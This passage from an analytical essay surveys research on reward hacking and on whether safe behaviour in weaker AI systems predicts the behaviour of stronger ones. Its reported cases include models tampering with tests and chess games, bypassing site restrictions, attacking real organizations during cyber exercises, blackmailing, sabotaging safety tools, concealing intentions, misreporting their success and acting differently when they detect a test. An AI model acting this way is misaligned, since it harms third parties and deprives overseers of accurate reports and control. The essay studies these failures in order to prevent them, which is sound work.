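"Tuesday" was about 50 times rarer than "forgotten" at the start but took only about nine times as long, whereas under simple sampling it would have taken about 50 times as long. Reinforcement learning shortens the wait because each rewarded use makes the next more likely. In related runs, the share for the word "silver" rose from almost nothing to about half in some 20 steps.

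Prime Intellect concludes that no exploit is rare enough to be safe, but its data support this only down to a frequency of about one story in 600. The company trained on 128 answers per step, so "Tuesday" appeared about once every five steps even before training. An exploit that occurs once in a million answers would appear about once in 7,800 steps, and training cannot reinforce it until it appears.

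The difficulty of the intended task also affected when the takeoff came. With "silver" as the hidden word, it came at step 38 when the intended task was nearly impossible, and at step 77 when the model could still make steady progress on that task.

A period of good behavior can also come between two periods of cheating. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) trained two models on coding problems where they could tamper with the tests. For about ten steps, the models tried to cheat and failed. They then mostly solved the problems honestly until about step 25, when they found a form of tampering that worked. That tampering dominated the rest of training. The pattern held in five repeated runs for each model. Someone who checked only at step 20 would have concluded that the models had given up cheating.

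*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) looked for signs that appear before cheating. At about step 27 of its training runs, the model became able to assess whether its own answers were correct, and at about step 47, to recognize what the proxy rewarded. Reasoning about how to exploit the proxy became common at about step 103, and sustained cheating began at about step 164. A developer watching for such reasoning would have had about 60 steps' warning.

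The timing of hacking is also partly predictable. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) collected 325 training runs on coding problems and defined onset as the first step at which at least half the sampled answers cheated. A higher rate of cheating before training did not reliably mean an earlier onset, and repeated runs with identical settings differed. Generating more answers per problem could make onset earlier, as expected if the model must first find the exploit by chance.

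Deng and colleagues then built a simple simulator of how cheating spreads from one problem to others. They fitted it to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model and used it to predict the onset in a 4-billion-parameter model. Its error for the median onset was 11.3%, compared with 23.5% for an estimate from five actual runs of the larger model. Sudden failures can therefore be predictable, but the method requires earlier runs in which researchers have already identified and labeled the exploit, so it cannot predict an exploit that nobody has seen.

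Some flawed rewards are bad enough to fail from the start, rather than after a period of good behavior. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), the model was already exploiting the checker in 56% of its answers when reinforcement learning began. After only 320 sampled answers, this had risen to 98%. The share of answers the checker accepted rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share that were correct fell from 30.5% to 2.2%.

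By contrast, the research group EleutherAI had trouble producing reward hacking at all. Its *Investigating reward hacking* describes about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. Reinforcement learning produced less cheating than the researchers expected, and they suspect that the Qwen 3 models they used tend not to generalize cheating from one problem to another. GPT-OSS models generalized it much more readily when the researchers trained them on examples.

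The severity of the damage may depend smoothly on the checker's flaws, even where the damage starts abruptly. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) trained models of 4 billion parameters against deliberately degraded checkers. The damage closely tracked the size of the checker's selection error, and rose 2.3 times as steeply when the checker was too generous as when it was too strict.

### Larger models and harder tasks

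If larger models are stronger optimizers, they should exploit a fixed proxy more. Pan and colleagues often found this, but the results for language models are mixed. When Gao and colleagues compared models of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, the gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence in both, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was similar. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters trained against a weak grader. The larger models gave better answers, but in all three, the share of newly earned credit that a stronger panel of graders rejected grew at a similar rate.

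*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studied models that answer questions about images and found less hacking in the larger ones. A larger model may be better at the intended task and so have less to gain from a shortcut. But the largest model, with 32 billion parameters, still hacked 11.9% of the time, even with the better of the study's two rewards.

*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) tested a way of training models to give consistent answers and found that its effect on reward hacking reversed with model size. In models of 7 to 20 billion parameters, the training reduced reward hacking in 58% of runs. At 70 billion parameters, it reduced hacking in none of the ten runs, and hacking rose by 23 percentage points on average. Ten runs is a small sample, but a developer who relied on results from the smaller models would have chosen a treatment that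 increased reward hacking in the larger ones.

A larger proxy doesn't reliably solve the problem either, despite Gao and colleagues' smooth curve. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight public reward models on pairs of good and exploitative answers, and one with 20 billion parameters did worse than several much smaller ones. Gao and colleagues varied size within one family and trained every proxy on the same data, whereas the public models differ in training as well as size.

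The type of training seems to matter more than size. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models, all since superseded, office-like tasks with tools and opportunities to take shortcuts. DeepSeek-V3 took a shortcut in 0.6% of cases. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which started from the same base model but learned mainly by reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9%. Their later training also differed in other ways, so reinforcement learning may not explain the whole gap.

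Thaman also made the tasks harder to solve honestly but left the shortcuts unchanged. Successful honest solutions took a median of 23 tool calls instead of 12, and all 13 models cheated more often. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, which had never cheated on the standard tasks, cheated on 1.8% and 1.2% of the harder ones. Neither increase is statistically significant on its own, but the pattern across all 13 models is. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) also found that five newer models cheated more as tasks became harder, in most of the settings it tested.

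When Thaman linked tasks into chains, cheating rose sharply at the fifth step and then leveled off. The fifth step was the first that the models could not check for themselves, because the grader used hidden data. Search power did not increase at that step, so a sudden rise in failures that looks like an optimization threshold can come from the task instead.

### Smooth averages and sudden failures

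In attacks on AI systems, the optimizer is an attacker who searches for inputs that cause a model to fail. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, found that the success rate rose smoothly with the computing power used in the attack, whether or not the model had been trained to resist it. The models ranged from 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters, and most were classifiers, which sort texts into categories such as spam and not spam. At any given model size, doubling the computing power of both sides favored the attacker. This advantage shrank in larger models, so defenders might eventually gain the advantage.

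This smooth curve is compatible with a threshold in every single case. Howe and colleagues counted the examples that a model classified correctly before an attack and wrongly after it. The attack either succeeds or fails on each example, and the average is smooth because different examples fail at different levels of effort. Gao and colleagues' gold score is also an average over many unrelated prompts.

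The traffic simulation had much less to average over. The choice between merging and stopping determined the whole result, so the result dropped suddenly when the agent switched. An AI that carries out one large plan is more like the traffic agent than like a model that answers thousands of separate prompts. A smooth curve from testing a model on many prompts is therefore weak evidence that an AI carrying out one large plan will fail gradually.

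The merging car and the takeoffs in reinforcement learning fit a threshold, although the takeoffs are steep curves that researchers can sometimes predict. Best-of-*n*, the growth of the peak with more data, and attack success fit smooth curves. Of these, only the best-of-*n* curve has passed a test far beyond the range used to choose it, and that test kept the same model, proxy and kind of search.

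Most of these experiments also leave the available strategies unchanged. Best-of-*n* picks among answers the model could already write, and reinforcement learning amplifies behavior that already occurs occasionally. They show what happens when a harmful strategy is rare, but reveal much less about what happens when a new ability first makes one possible. Pan and colleagues came closest to testing this when they gave the traffic agent finer control. True reward fell even though the proxy score hardly changed.

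Outside the laboratory, the intended value is also much harder to measure. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) shows that developers can predict a model's measured reward in a long training run from the early part of the run, because the reward follows an S-shaped curve. But measured reward can keep rising as predicted while true performance falls, as happened in Gao and colleagues' experiments. They could detect the fall only because they had a gold model to measure it with. They also warned that their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and that systems able to do so might abruptly depart from the trend.

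## Does the argument apply to language models, and do they already show these failures?

Developers train a language model to predict text, then use reinforcement learning to make highly rated answers more common. They do not build it to search for the strategy with the highest score. Researchers disagree about whether this training produces the kind of optimizer the argument requires. The disagreement began years before chatbots were widely used.

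### Does the argument need an explicit goal?

In his comment on Arbital, Christiano treats the nearest unblocked strategy as a reason to reject AIs that pursue "an explicit and directly defined goal". Nobody can write down human values exactly, so he thinks an AI meant to serve people must not maximize a written definition of those values. He also suggests, as a charitable reading, that AI researchers who dismiss the problem may mean that advanced AI will not consist of agents with explicit goals, rather than that such agents would be safe.

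Yudkowsky was discussing Christiano's proposal for an approval-directed agent when he bet that the alternatives would also maximize something. Such an agent takes the action it expects a human overseer to rate highest. Nobody has to write down a goal for it, but if Yudkowsky was right, the action it chooses might be one that the overseer has misunderstood. None of the preconditions he gives for the problem requires an explicit goal. The problem depends on whether something searches a rich domain for a high score, whatever form the score takes.

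Language models support part of each position. As Christiano predicted, the leading systems don't run on a written definition of human happiness with a list of penalties attached. But the reward in reinforcement learning is still a proxy, even if the finished model contains no stated goal. Best-of-*n* is also a search, and so is an agent trying one approach after another until a check passes. All three processes can find something the designers didn't want.

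### Deep learning and extreme values

The alignment researcher Quintin Pope argues that intuitions from classical optimization are poor guides to deep learning. For example, he disputes the claim, made by Russell among others, that an optimizer will often set the variables missing from its objective to extreme values. A neural network's parameters mostly don't grow to extremes in training, although a few types can reach into the hundreds. In one theoretical limit, the average change in a parameter shrinks to zero as networks become very wide.

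Pope rightly calls this example mostly irrelevant. Russell's variables describe the world, such as how long a journey takes, not the program's internal parameters. A travel program could have moderate parameters and still plan trips that leave people sleeping on station benches.

Pope's better argument is that heavy optimization toward a measure needn't produce a system that pursues it. OpenAI trained GPT-3, an early language model, to reduce its prediction error on text. But GPT-3 doesn't behave as though low error were its goal, and if someone asked it to choose its own training text, it wouldn't pick the most predictable text available. Similarly, people's brains learn partly by predicting what they will see, but people don't spend their days in dark rooms, where prediction would be easiest.

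GPT-3 had no chance to learn such a preference, though, because its training text was fixed and its outputs could not make the next passage easier. Reinforcement learning does reward choices. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an experiment on this difference, in which the company deliberately trained a large model on 80 real training tasks that it knew were open to cheating. The model became strongly motivated to get high scores. In simulations, it broke out of its test environment, attacked outside systems and was willing to tamper with its own reward function. An Anthropic paper from November 2025 had already reported a similar spread from cheating to other misconduct. According to IBTimes UK's *Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward*, the model in that study hid its intentions and sabotaged safety tools, although nobody had trained it to do either.

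The gap Pope describes between what training measures and what a model pursues can therefore close. It doesn't always, since the same large model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models showed no behavior as severe in the same simulations.

### When sampling becomes optimization

Another reason language models might avoid these failures is that they imitate their training data. An image generator trained on photographs of faces will produce ordinary faces, because it samples from the range it learned. Searching for the image that a face detector scores highest would probably produce something no person would call a face. If language models are like the generator, edge instantiation should be rare.

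The contrast weakens when the sample must also be very good. Suppose random button presses have a one in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of getting past the first boss in a twenty-minute video game. Drawing a random game *from those that succeed* means finding a winning strategy, which is what an optimizer does. A milder version is already in common use. Keeping the best of 1,000 answers is much like drawing one from the top thousandth.

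In practice, however, a model trained on a million random games would never have seen a success, so its response to a request for one would depend on how it generalized. It might play badly. This is a good reason to doubt that conditional sampling gives unlimited search power, but it doesn't show that the method is safe, because the training data give the least evidence about how the model will respond to such requests.

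Imitation can also cause harm without any search. In 2025, Anthropic found that its Claude models would blackmail people in some test scenarios. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports that the company traced the behavior to internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on self-preservation. If that is correct, the model learned to blackmail from its training text, and the weak-optimizer argument barely applies to this case.

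### Consistent and inconsistent errors

If language models are maximizers of some wrong goal, they should fail in the same direction each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested whether they do. They gave the same task to the same model at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

Error = Bias² + Variance

Bias is the consistent part of a model's error, such as choosing the same wrong answer every time, and variance is the part that changes from run to run. Error-incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance. It is 0 if the model always fails in the same way and 1 if its failures have no consistent direction.

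The models were Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 family, all well behind today's. The tasks included multiple-choice questions in science and general knowledge, repairs to real software, and questions about how an AI should behave. In every setting, errors became less consistent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Difficulty alone doesn't explain this, because when the researchers split a model's answers to each question into a longer and a shorter half, the halves were about equally accurate, but the longer half was much more erratic.

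The effect of model size depended on question difficulty. On easy questions, larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than small ones. On the hardest questions, inconsistency stayed level or rose with size, though that trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to copy the steps of a simple optimizer moving toward the lowest point of a curved surface. As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance, meaning they learned the correct target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

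In their summary of the work, Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of goals the systems were not trained to pursue. They imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry while the reactor melts down. This counts against treating present models as steady maximizers. It also suggests that they are weak optimizers partly because they fail to stay on task.

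The study is much less reassuring about flawed proxies. Its tasks had clear right answers, and its authors did not think the training objectives were meaningfully wrong for them. They further divide bias into a model's departure from its training objective and the objective's departure from what people intended. They worry that the second part would come to dominate if the objective were badly specified, because greater capability reduces the other sources of error but not this one. This is close to the weak-optimizer argument, and it is why they recommend more work on reward hacking.

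A model can also score as highly incoherent on this measure even if it searches persistently within a single run. Suppose a model passes a software test in a share *p* of its runs. Its average squared error is 1 − *p*, its squared bias is (1 − *p*)², and its variance is *p*(1 − *p*), so the share of its error that comes from inconsistency is exactly *p*. A model that does well in 99 runs out of 100 and finds a disastrous exploit in the other would therefore score as 99% incoherent. Harder tasks have lower pass rates, which would tend to lower the score, so this property doesn't explain away the finding about long tasks.

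### Workarounds and break-ins

Several incidents in 2026 involved that kind of determination. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, describes the mildest. Claude ran commands on a server by exploiting a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, reached data that a site had restricted, and got around limits on its own web-reading tool. In most of these cases, Claude met a restriction and found another way to continue instead of stopping. Some of the websites belonged to government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal. It then cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026).

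These cases resemble the nearest unblocked strategy. In Arbital's story a penalty lowers the score of a bad plan, while here a barrier made the obvious plan fail. Either way, the search moved on to a close substitute. The proxy here was task completion, which gave no weight to the barrier's purpose.

Four more serious incidents happened during cybersecurity exercises, in which a model has to retrieve a secret from a target machine. The instructions told Claude it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Anthropic's September assessment describes runs of roughly 10 to 34 hours in which Claude models attacked real organizations while trying to get the secret. In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, then used a leaked credential to enter a security company's database.

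A mistake in the setup expanded the strategy space here. In a properly sealed environment, the same model could not have reached any of these systems and would have looked safer than it was. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned exercise and no attempt to hide evidence. The incidents are therefore closer to the first form of context disaster, in which new options change which strategy is best, than to a treacherous turn.

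Mythos 5's reasoning complicates that verdict, because the model kept writing that its surroundings were simulated despite good evidence that they were real. When researchers replayed the run with stronger evidence, the model wrote more often that it might be doing real harm, but it kept attacking. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning and lists it and recklessness as the two faults behind the incidents.

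Estimates of how often this happens vary widely by setting. Anthropic's first search of about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests in which Claude might have had internet access found three incidents, comprising six runs. A reviewer reading a few hundred of those records would probably have found nothing. In a simulated replica of the worst incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, deliberately gave the same model internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations in 9 of the institute's 43 runs.

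Chance also affected the outcome within a single setting. An internal research model broke into outside accounts, realized that they were real and stopped. When researchers reran the episode from various points, the model usually continued the attack. The institute's 9 failures in 43 runs would count as 79% inconsistent by Hägele and colleagues' measure if each run were scored as pass or fail. An unreliable optimizer can still do a lot of damage in the runs where it continues.

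### How often models cheat

Studies of reward hacking measure milder and more frequent behavior. In a 2025 experiment by Palisade Research, models played chess against an engine they could not beat fairly. Ward (2026) reports in *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* that OpenAI's o3 never won honestly but often won by tampering with the game.

The security company Gray Swan published a broader comparison in December 2026. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one scenario, an agent had to free up storage that several teams shared. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports further results.

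A month earlier, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reported early results from an unfinished Goodhart Labs benchmark of tasks with tempting shortcuts.

| Test | Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Unwinnable chess | o1-preview | 36% (attempts) |
| Unwinnable chess | o3 | 88% |
| Gray Swan | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Gray Swan | Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
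| Gray Swan | Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gray Swan | Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gray Swan | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |
| Goodhart Labs | Claude Fable 5.2 | about 10% |
| Goodhart Labs | Claude Opus 5.5 | about 30% |

The two Claude models cheat equally often on Gray Swan's test, but one cheats three times as often as the other on Goodhart Labs' benchmark. Opus 5.5's rate differs about sevenfold between the two tests. A model's cheating rate therefore means little unless we know which tasks it was measured on.

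Rates in ordinary use appear to be lower. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions in which people used AI to write software. In a public collection, the agent seriously misrepresented its success in 1.8% of sessions and seriously weakened monitoring or review without permission in 1.9%. In sessions from Zhang's own organization, Transluce, the figures were 0.1% and zero. Zhang used a language model to judge the sessions. The definition of severity was strict, so these figures leave out many smaller exaggerations.

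Training produces small-scale versions of edge instantiation. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that a model in training was exploiting an honesty reward by adding excessive disclaimers and caveats. The model was also writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that had no reviewer. Anthropic discarded three days of training and resumed from an earlier version. It later froze its training tasks for about a month to check them and flagged more than 10% for problems including reward hacking, broken tasks and configuration errors.

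### What mild failures do to the argument

In these results, present systems regularly find some strategies on which their objectives go wrong, which counts against the claim that they cannot. They may still be unable to find more extreme strategies, such as those in the smile stories, but developers can already study the tendency in the failures that have occurred. A follow-up to Anthropic's blackmail research argues for collecting concrete examples, because once developers have seen an agent alter records, hide a code change or mislabel a transcript, they can measure similar failures and build safeguards against them.

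However, mild failures prepare people for worse ones only if people recognize them and can judge how much worse they may get, and the early warnings have been incomplete. Anthropic had described milder recklessness and biased reasoning in earlier models before the break-ins came to light, so the type of failure was familiar. But its checks before release had not shown how severe the problem was, because it had never tested an exercise that gave mixed signals about whether the surroundings were real and had no permitted solution. During training, some human reviewers also dismissed automated warnings about flawed tasks as false alarms.

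Developers must also fix the cause, which the programmers in the happiness story failed to do. Researchers disagree about whether the newest models cheat less because developers fixed the cause or because they only patched the behavior.

There is good evidence that these failures can be fixed. Anthropic found that biased reasoning had generally declined across its released models, and that adding more alignment training reduced it on a test the company had kept out of training, where a patch for known cases should not have helped. Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time in the simulated replica of the worst break-in, compared with 80% for Mythos 5. OpenAI reports in the system card for GPT-6 Astra, a safety report published with the model, that Astra is significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take destructive or unauthorized actions in realistic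 settings.

The rival explanation is that models have become better at recognizing tests, or at cheating in ways that graders miss. On one task with an obvious shortcut, peralice added a line saying the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. Fable 5.2's cheating fell from 34% of runs to 7%, while its predecessor's barely changed, from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 had also made false statements about its solutions that were convincing enough that peralice at first suspected the graders were wrong. It still cheated on an ordinary coding task with accidental flaws. The work took only a couple of days, and peralice presents it as tentative.

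Anthropic's own data don't settle the question. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that awareness of being tested shaped a substantive choice in 43% of the audit records for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. Anthropic gave little or no estimate of whether that awareness made the model behave better or worse.

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations during real use at OpenAI. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the purpose of the test changed its performance substantially, and a correct purpose had the opposite effect to an incorrect one. A model that mistakes a safety test for a test of persistence may ignore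 a warning that it would respect in real use.

The decline on a test kept out of training makes it likely that some of the improvement is real. Peralice's result suggests that some of the improvement depends on the model detecting what the test is for. To that extent, the tendency behind the failures remains, but developers no longer see the mild failures that would have alerted them to it.

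## How much does good behavior in a weak system tell us about a stronger one?

The safety test objection assumes that careful testing would show whether an AI is safe. As Danaher points out in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* (2015), this means inferring by induction what the AI is really like from how it seems.

Yudkowsky argues on Arbital that a weak AI and a strong one are like two different barrels, so what we draw from one may not tell us what is in the other. If an AI that was harmless while weak became harmful when strong, people who expect alignment to be difficult would, according to Arbital, rate the justified surprise at about 1 on a scale from 1 to 10.

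Testing can also fail before this question comes up. The fastest-moving project may not test carefully. The AI may affect the outside world through the people observing it. A strict enough test may reject every design anyone knows how to build, until somebody gives up and lowers the standard.

### The con man and the five-dollar bills

Danaher's main worry was the treacherous turn. He wrote that if an AI might be behaving well only to get out, it seems that no amount of evidence could ever rule out a later betrayal. Yudkowsky agrees when the evidence is short-term outward behavior. He imagines someone who is due to hand over a billion dollars on Wednesday, in a deal that would let a con man steal ten billion instead. Asking this person for five-dollar bills on Tuesday wouldn't help, because an altruist and a con man would both hand them over.

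The *likelihood ratio* measures how strongly such an observation favors one hypothesis over a rival. It is the probability of the observation if the first hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the rival is true. Multiplying the odds before the observation by this ratio gives the odds after it. If con men and altruists are both certain to hand over a bill, the ratio is 1, and even a thousand bills leave the odds unchanged.

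Tests can still rule out AIs that misbehave openly. Suppose an AI has a 50% chance of being safe, a 40% chance of being unsafe in a way that tests reveal, and a 10% chance of being unsafe but able to imitate a safe one. Enough clean tests rule out the second possibility, so the chance that the AI is safe rises to 50/60, or about 83%. More tests of the same kind can't raise it further.

Yudkowsky later wrote a version with a Ponzi scheme, in *‘Empiricism!’ as Anti-Epistemology* (2024). A defender of the scheme appeals to observation, since everyone can see the operator paying his early investors. The skeptic accepts the observation, but a dishonest operator would also pay at this stage, to attract new investors.

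The con man and the Ponzi operator deceive people, but the weak-optimizer argument doesn't require deceit. The travel program that can search only direct flights may find 10,000 sensible journeys in a row. Those journeys are almost no evidence about what it would do with every bus timetable in Europe, because a program that took the traveler's sleep into account would mostly have picked the same flights. The likelihood ratio is again close to 1.

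The two cases need different tests. A tester can expose the travel program by loading the bus timetables and running it in a simulation. That won't expose a con man who suspects he is in a simulation, because he will keep handing over five-dollar bills.

### The comparison with skeptical theism

Danaher compares the treacherous turn to skeptical theism, a reply to the argument that apparently pointless suffering is evidence against a benevolent God. A standard example is a deer that dies unseen in a forest fire. Skeptical theists answer that people know too little about possible goods and evils to conclude that the suffering is pointless. Critics object that this leads to moral paralysis, because a skeptical theist who finds a badly injured child in the woods can't tell whether a rescue would prevent an evil or frustrate a greater good.

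In Danaher's view, Bostrom makes the same argument in reverse. Both positions appeal to a superior mind with hidden long-term plans to deny that we can infer how things are from how they seem. The consequences are more limited in Bostrom's case, since only beliefs about AI are affected, but Danaher thought they could still be serious. A sufficiently clever AI might pretend to be stupid. For all anyone could tell, he wrote, Google's self-driving car or IBM's question-answering system Watson might already be biding its time.

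Danaher drew two opposite conclusions from this and did not simply choose one. The first is that Bostrom's idea is absurd and needs revision, much as people rightly ignore in daily life Hume's argument that past sunrises can't prove the sun will rise tomorrow. The second is that Bostrom is right, in which case people should be even more worried than he is and shut down AI research. Danaher saw one reason to favor the second. If God made everything, then everything people see is some evidence about God's intentions, but tests in a closed environment reveal only a little about an AI's intentions.

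Yudkowsky replies that the two inferences differ in how natural they are. Anyone can work out that a con man would learn to give a warm handshake, and wanting more than a handshake before investing ten million dollars isn't radical skepticism. By contrast, someone who had never heard of smallpox would not expect a benevolent superintelligence to create it. In terms of likelihood ratios, smallpox is evidence against such a being, and the skeptical theist must explain it away. But we would expect a deceptive AI to behave well in a test.

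This is a good answer to the comparison. It also makes the Watson example much less troubling, because evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1 is no reason to become more suspicious, and other evidence in 2015 gave people excellent reason to think that Watson couldn't plan a deception. The suspicion that troubled Danaher is appropriate only for AIs that people already have some reason to think could deceive them deliberately.

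### What a clean test is worth

For a weak optimizer with no hidden plans, the value of a test can be calculated. In the one-in-a-million model, let the proxy be either flawed, with one exploit per million options, or sound, with none. A tester starts at even odds and would recognize an exploit on sight. A sound proxy gives a clean run every time. If the proxy is flawed, and a share *p* of the options are exploits, the chance that *k* runs of *n* options each are all clean is

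(1 − *p*)ⁿᵏ ≈ exp(−*pnk*).

This is also the likelihood ratio of flawed to sound, because the chance of clean runs under a sound proxy is 1.

| Clean runs | Options per run | Exploits, if flawed | Likelihood ratio | Belief in a flaw afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 100 | one in a million | 0.97 | 49% |
| 30,000 | 100 | one in a million | 0.05 | 5% |
| 300 | 10,000 | one in a million | 0.05 | 5% |
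| 300 | 10,000 | one in a billion | 0.997 | 49.9% |

Three hundred runs without a failure provide almost no evidence against exploits if the system considers 100 options per run, but strong evidence if it considers 10,000. If the exploits are a thousand times rarer, even the runs with 10,000 options provide almost no evidence.

Only the total number of options searched matters, so 30,000 weak searches provide as much evidence as 300 searches that are each a hundred times larger. This holds only if each search takes a fresh sample from the same strategy space. If the exploits depend on kinds of strategy that only the stronger system can find, the likelihood ratio is exactly 1, and a billion clean runs of the weak system would leave the tester at the even odds they started with.

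In practice nobody knows how rare the exploits are. Suppose the proxy has a 50% chance of being sound, a 25% chance of having one exploit per million options and a 25% chance of having one per billion. After 300 clean runs of 10,000 options each, the chance of a flaw falls from 50% to 34%, and nearly all of that 34% is the chance of the rarer kind. The risk that a single search finds an exploit falls from 16% to 1% if it covers a million options, but only from 41% to 22% if it covers a billion. Within one strategy space, then, clean tests are good evidence about a somewhat stronger search, but weaker evidence as the gap widens.

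A standard way of reporting test results can hide how often a stronger system would fail. If a system completes 300 runs without a failure, we can rule out, with 95% confidence, a failure rate above about 1% per run, but only for that system. If it searches 10,000 options per run, a 1% failure rate means that about one option in a million is an exploit. A stronger system that searches a million options per run would then find an exploit in about 63% of its runs.

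### Forecasting rare failures

A test without failures gives more information if testers can measure how close the system came to failing. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) developed a method for this in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They were concerned that developers test a language model on hundreds or thousands of queries, while a released model answers billions a day.

Each query has an *elicitation probability*, the chance that a randomly sampled answer to it will show the harmful behavior. A query that the model refuses 999 times in 1,000 has an elicitation probability of 0.1%, but an ordinary test would usually miss the harmful answer. Jones and colleagues estimate this probability for every test query and extrapolate from the ten highest.

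The extrapolation relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. They convert each elicitation probability *p* into a score, ψ = −log(−log *p*), and fit a straight line,

log(1/*n*) = *a*ψ + *b*,

where one query in *n* scores ψ or higher. The line implies that −log *p* shrinks by the same factor each time *n* grows tenfold. For example, if the riskiest query in 100 has a probability of 10⁻⁸ and the riskiest in 1,000 has 10⁻⁴, the exponent has halved. The forecast is then 10⁻² for the riskiest in 10,000 and 10⁻¹ for the riskiest in 100,000.

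In the main experiments, another model wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. Jones and colleagues used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. Of the forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% of all forecasts. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some of the remaining forecasts must have been very far off. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries instead of the riskiest few.

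Jones and colleagues also tried the method on misaligned choices. They generated 100,000 system prompts, which are standing instructions that might, for instance, set up a model as a medical or sales assistant. They then asked the model multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. In the cases that matter most, where no prompt in the test sample had made the bad answer more likely than the good one, the forecast of the bad answer's highest probability was off by 0.14 on average, slightly better than the simpler method's 0.18. They warn that answers to multiple-choice questions may not match what a model does in open-ended situations.

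Taking the riskiest of *n* queries is a search, much like best-of-*n*, so these results show that testers can sometimes predict what a search a hundred times larger will find. This works because testers can measure a rare failure's small probability before anyone sees it happen. They couldn't do this for the exploits in the one-in-a-million model, where each option is either an exploit or perfectly ordinary.

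The experiments kept the model and the source of queries fixed, so they did not cover attackers who adapt to the model's refusals or people who use it in new ways. The largest extrapolation was about a thousandfold. Jones and colleagues expect the method to work for billions of queries, but generating that many to check would have been too expensive. The forecasts also concern the model tested, and a more capable successor could have a different curve.

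### Evidence that could carry further

Testing several models of increasing capability would help fill this gap. If elicitation probabilities rose steadily from one model to the next, developers could predict a failure while it was still too rare for ordinary tests to catch. Such trends are useful when milder or rarer versions of a failure come first. They would not have predicted the traffic agent that suddenly stopped merging, or the consistency training that reduced reward hacking in smaller models but increased it in the largest.

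Testers can also search for failures deliberately. If directing the search makes each option they examine a thousand times more likely to be an exploit, then 300 clean runs of 10,000 options reduce belief in a one-in-a-billion flaw to 5%, instead of 49.9%. Jones and colleagues mention two ways to direct the search, optimizing the prompts and training the model further until it shows the behavior, but note that both can mislead. Testers may find failures too rare to matter in use, or miss a real one because they looked in the wrong place or stopped too early.

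Forecasts can help decide where to look for failures. Jones and colleagues used them to choose between a cheap model and an expensive one for writing hostile queries on a fixed budget. The forecasts identified the better model in 63% of cases, compared with 54% for always picking the model that was better more often. When the choice made a large difference, the forecasts were right in 79% of cases.

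With an explicit proxy, testers can check strategies that the AI can't yet find. They can work out how the travel program would score a fifty-hour journey with two nights on station benches. If the journey is a euro cheaper than the flight, they know the program would choose it once someone adds the bus timetables. But somebody has to think of the bad strategy first, and a finished language model has no written scoring rule to consult. The reward used to train it is a partial substitute.

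The remaining possibility is to look inside the AI. Yudkowsky limits his claim about the con man to outward behavior, and he suggests doing business only with people who have worn a thought recorder since birth. The recording would include their first thought about how to fool thought recorders. For an AI, this would mean a permanent log that captures its first intention to hide something, before the AI can act on it. In the passages Danaher quotes, Bostrom is less hopeful because an AI that formed this intention might quickly disguise it as some innocent process.

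A log of an honest weak optimizer's plans would show nothing wrong, because the harmful plan doesn't exist yet. Inspectors would have to find the proxy it optimizes. An engineer who discovers that the travel program compares only prices can predict the station benches without seeing the program choose them.
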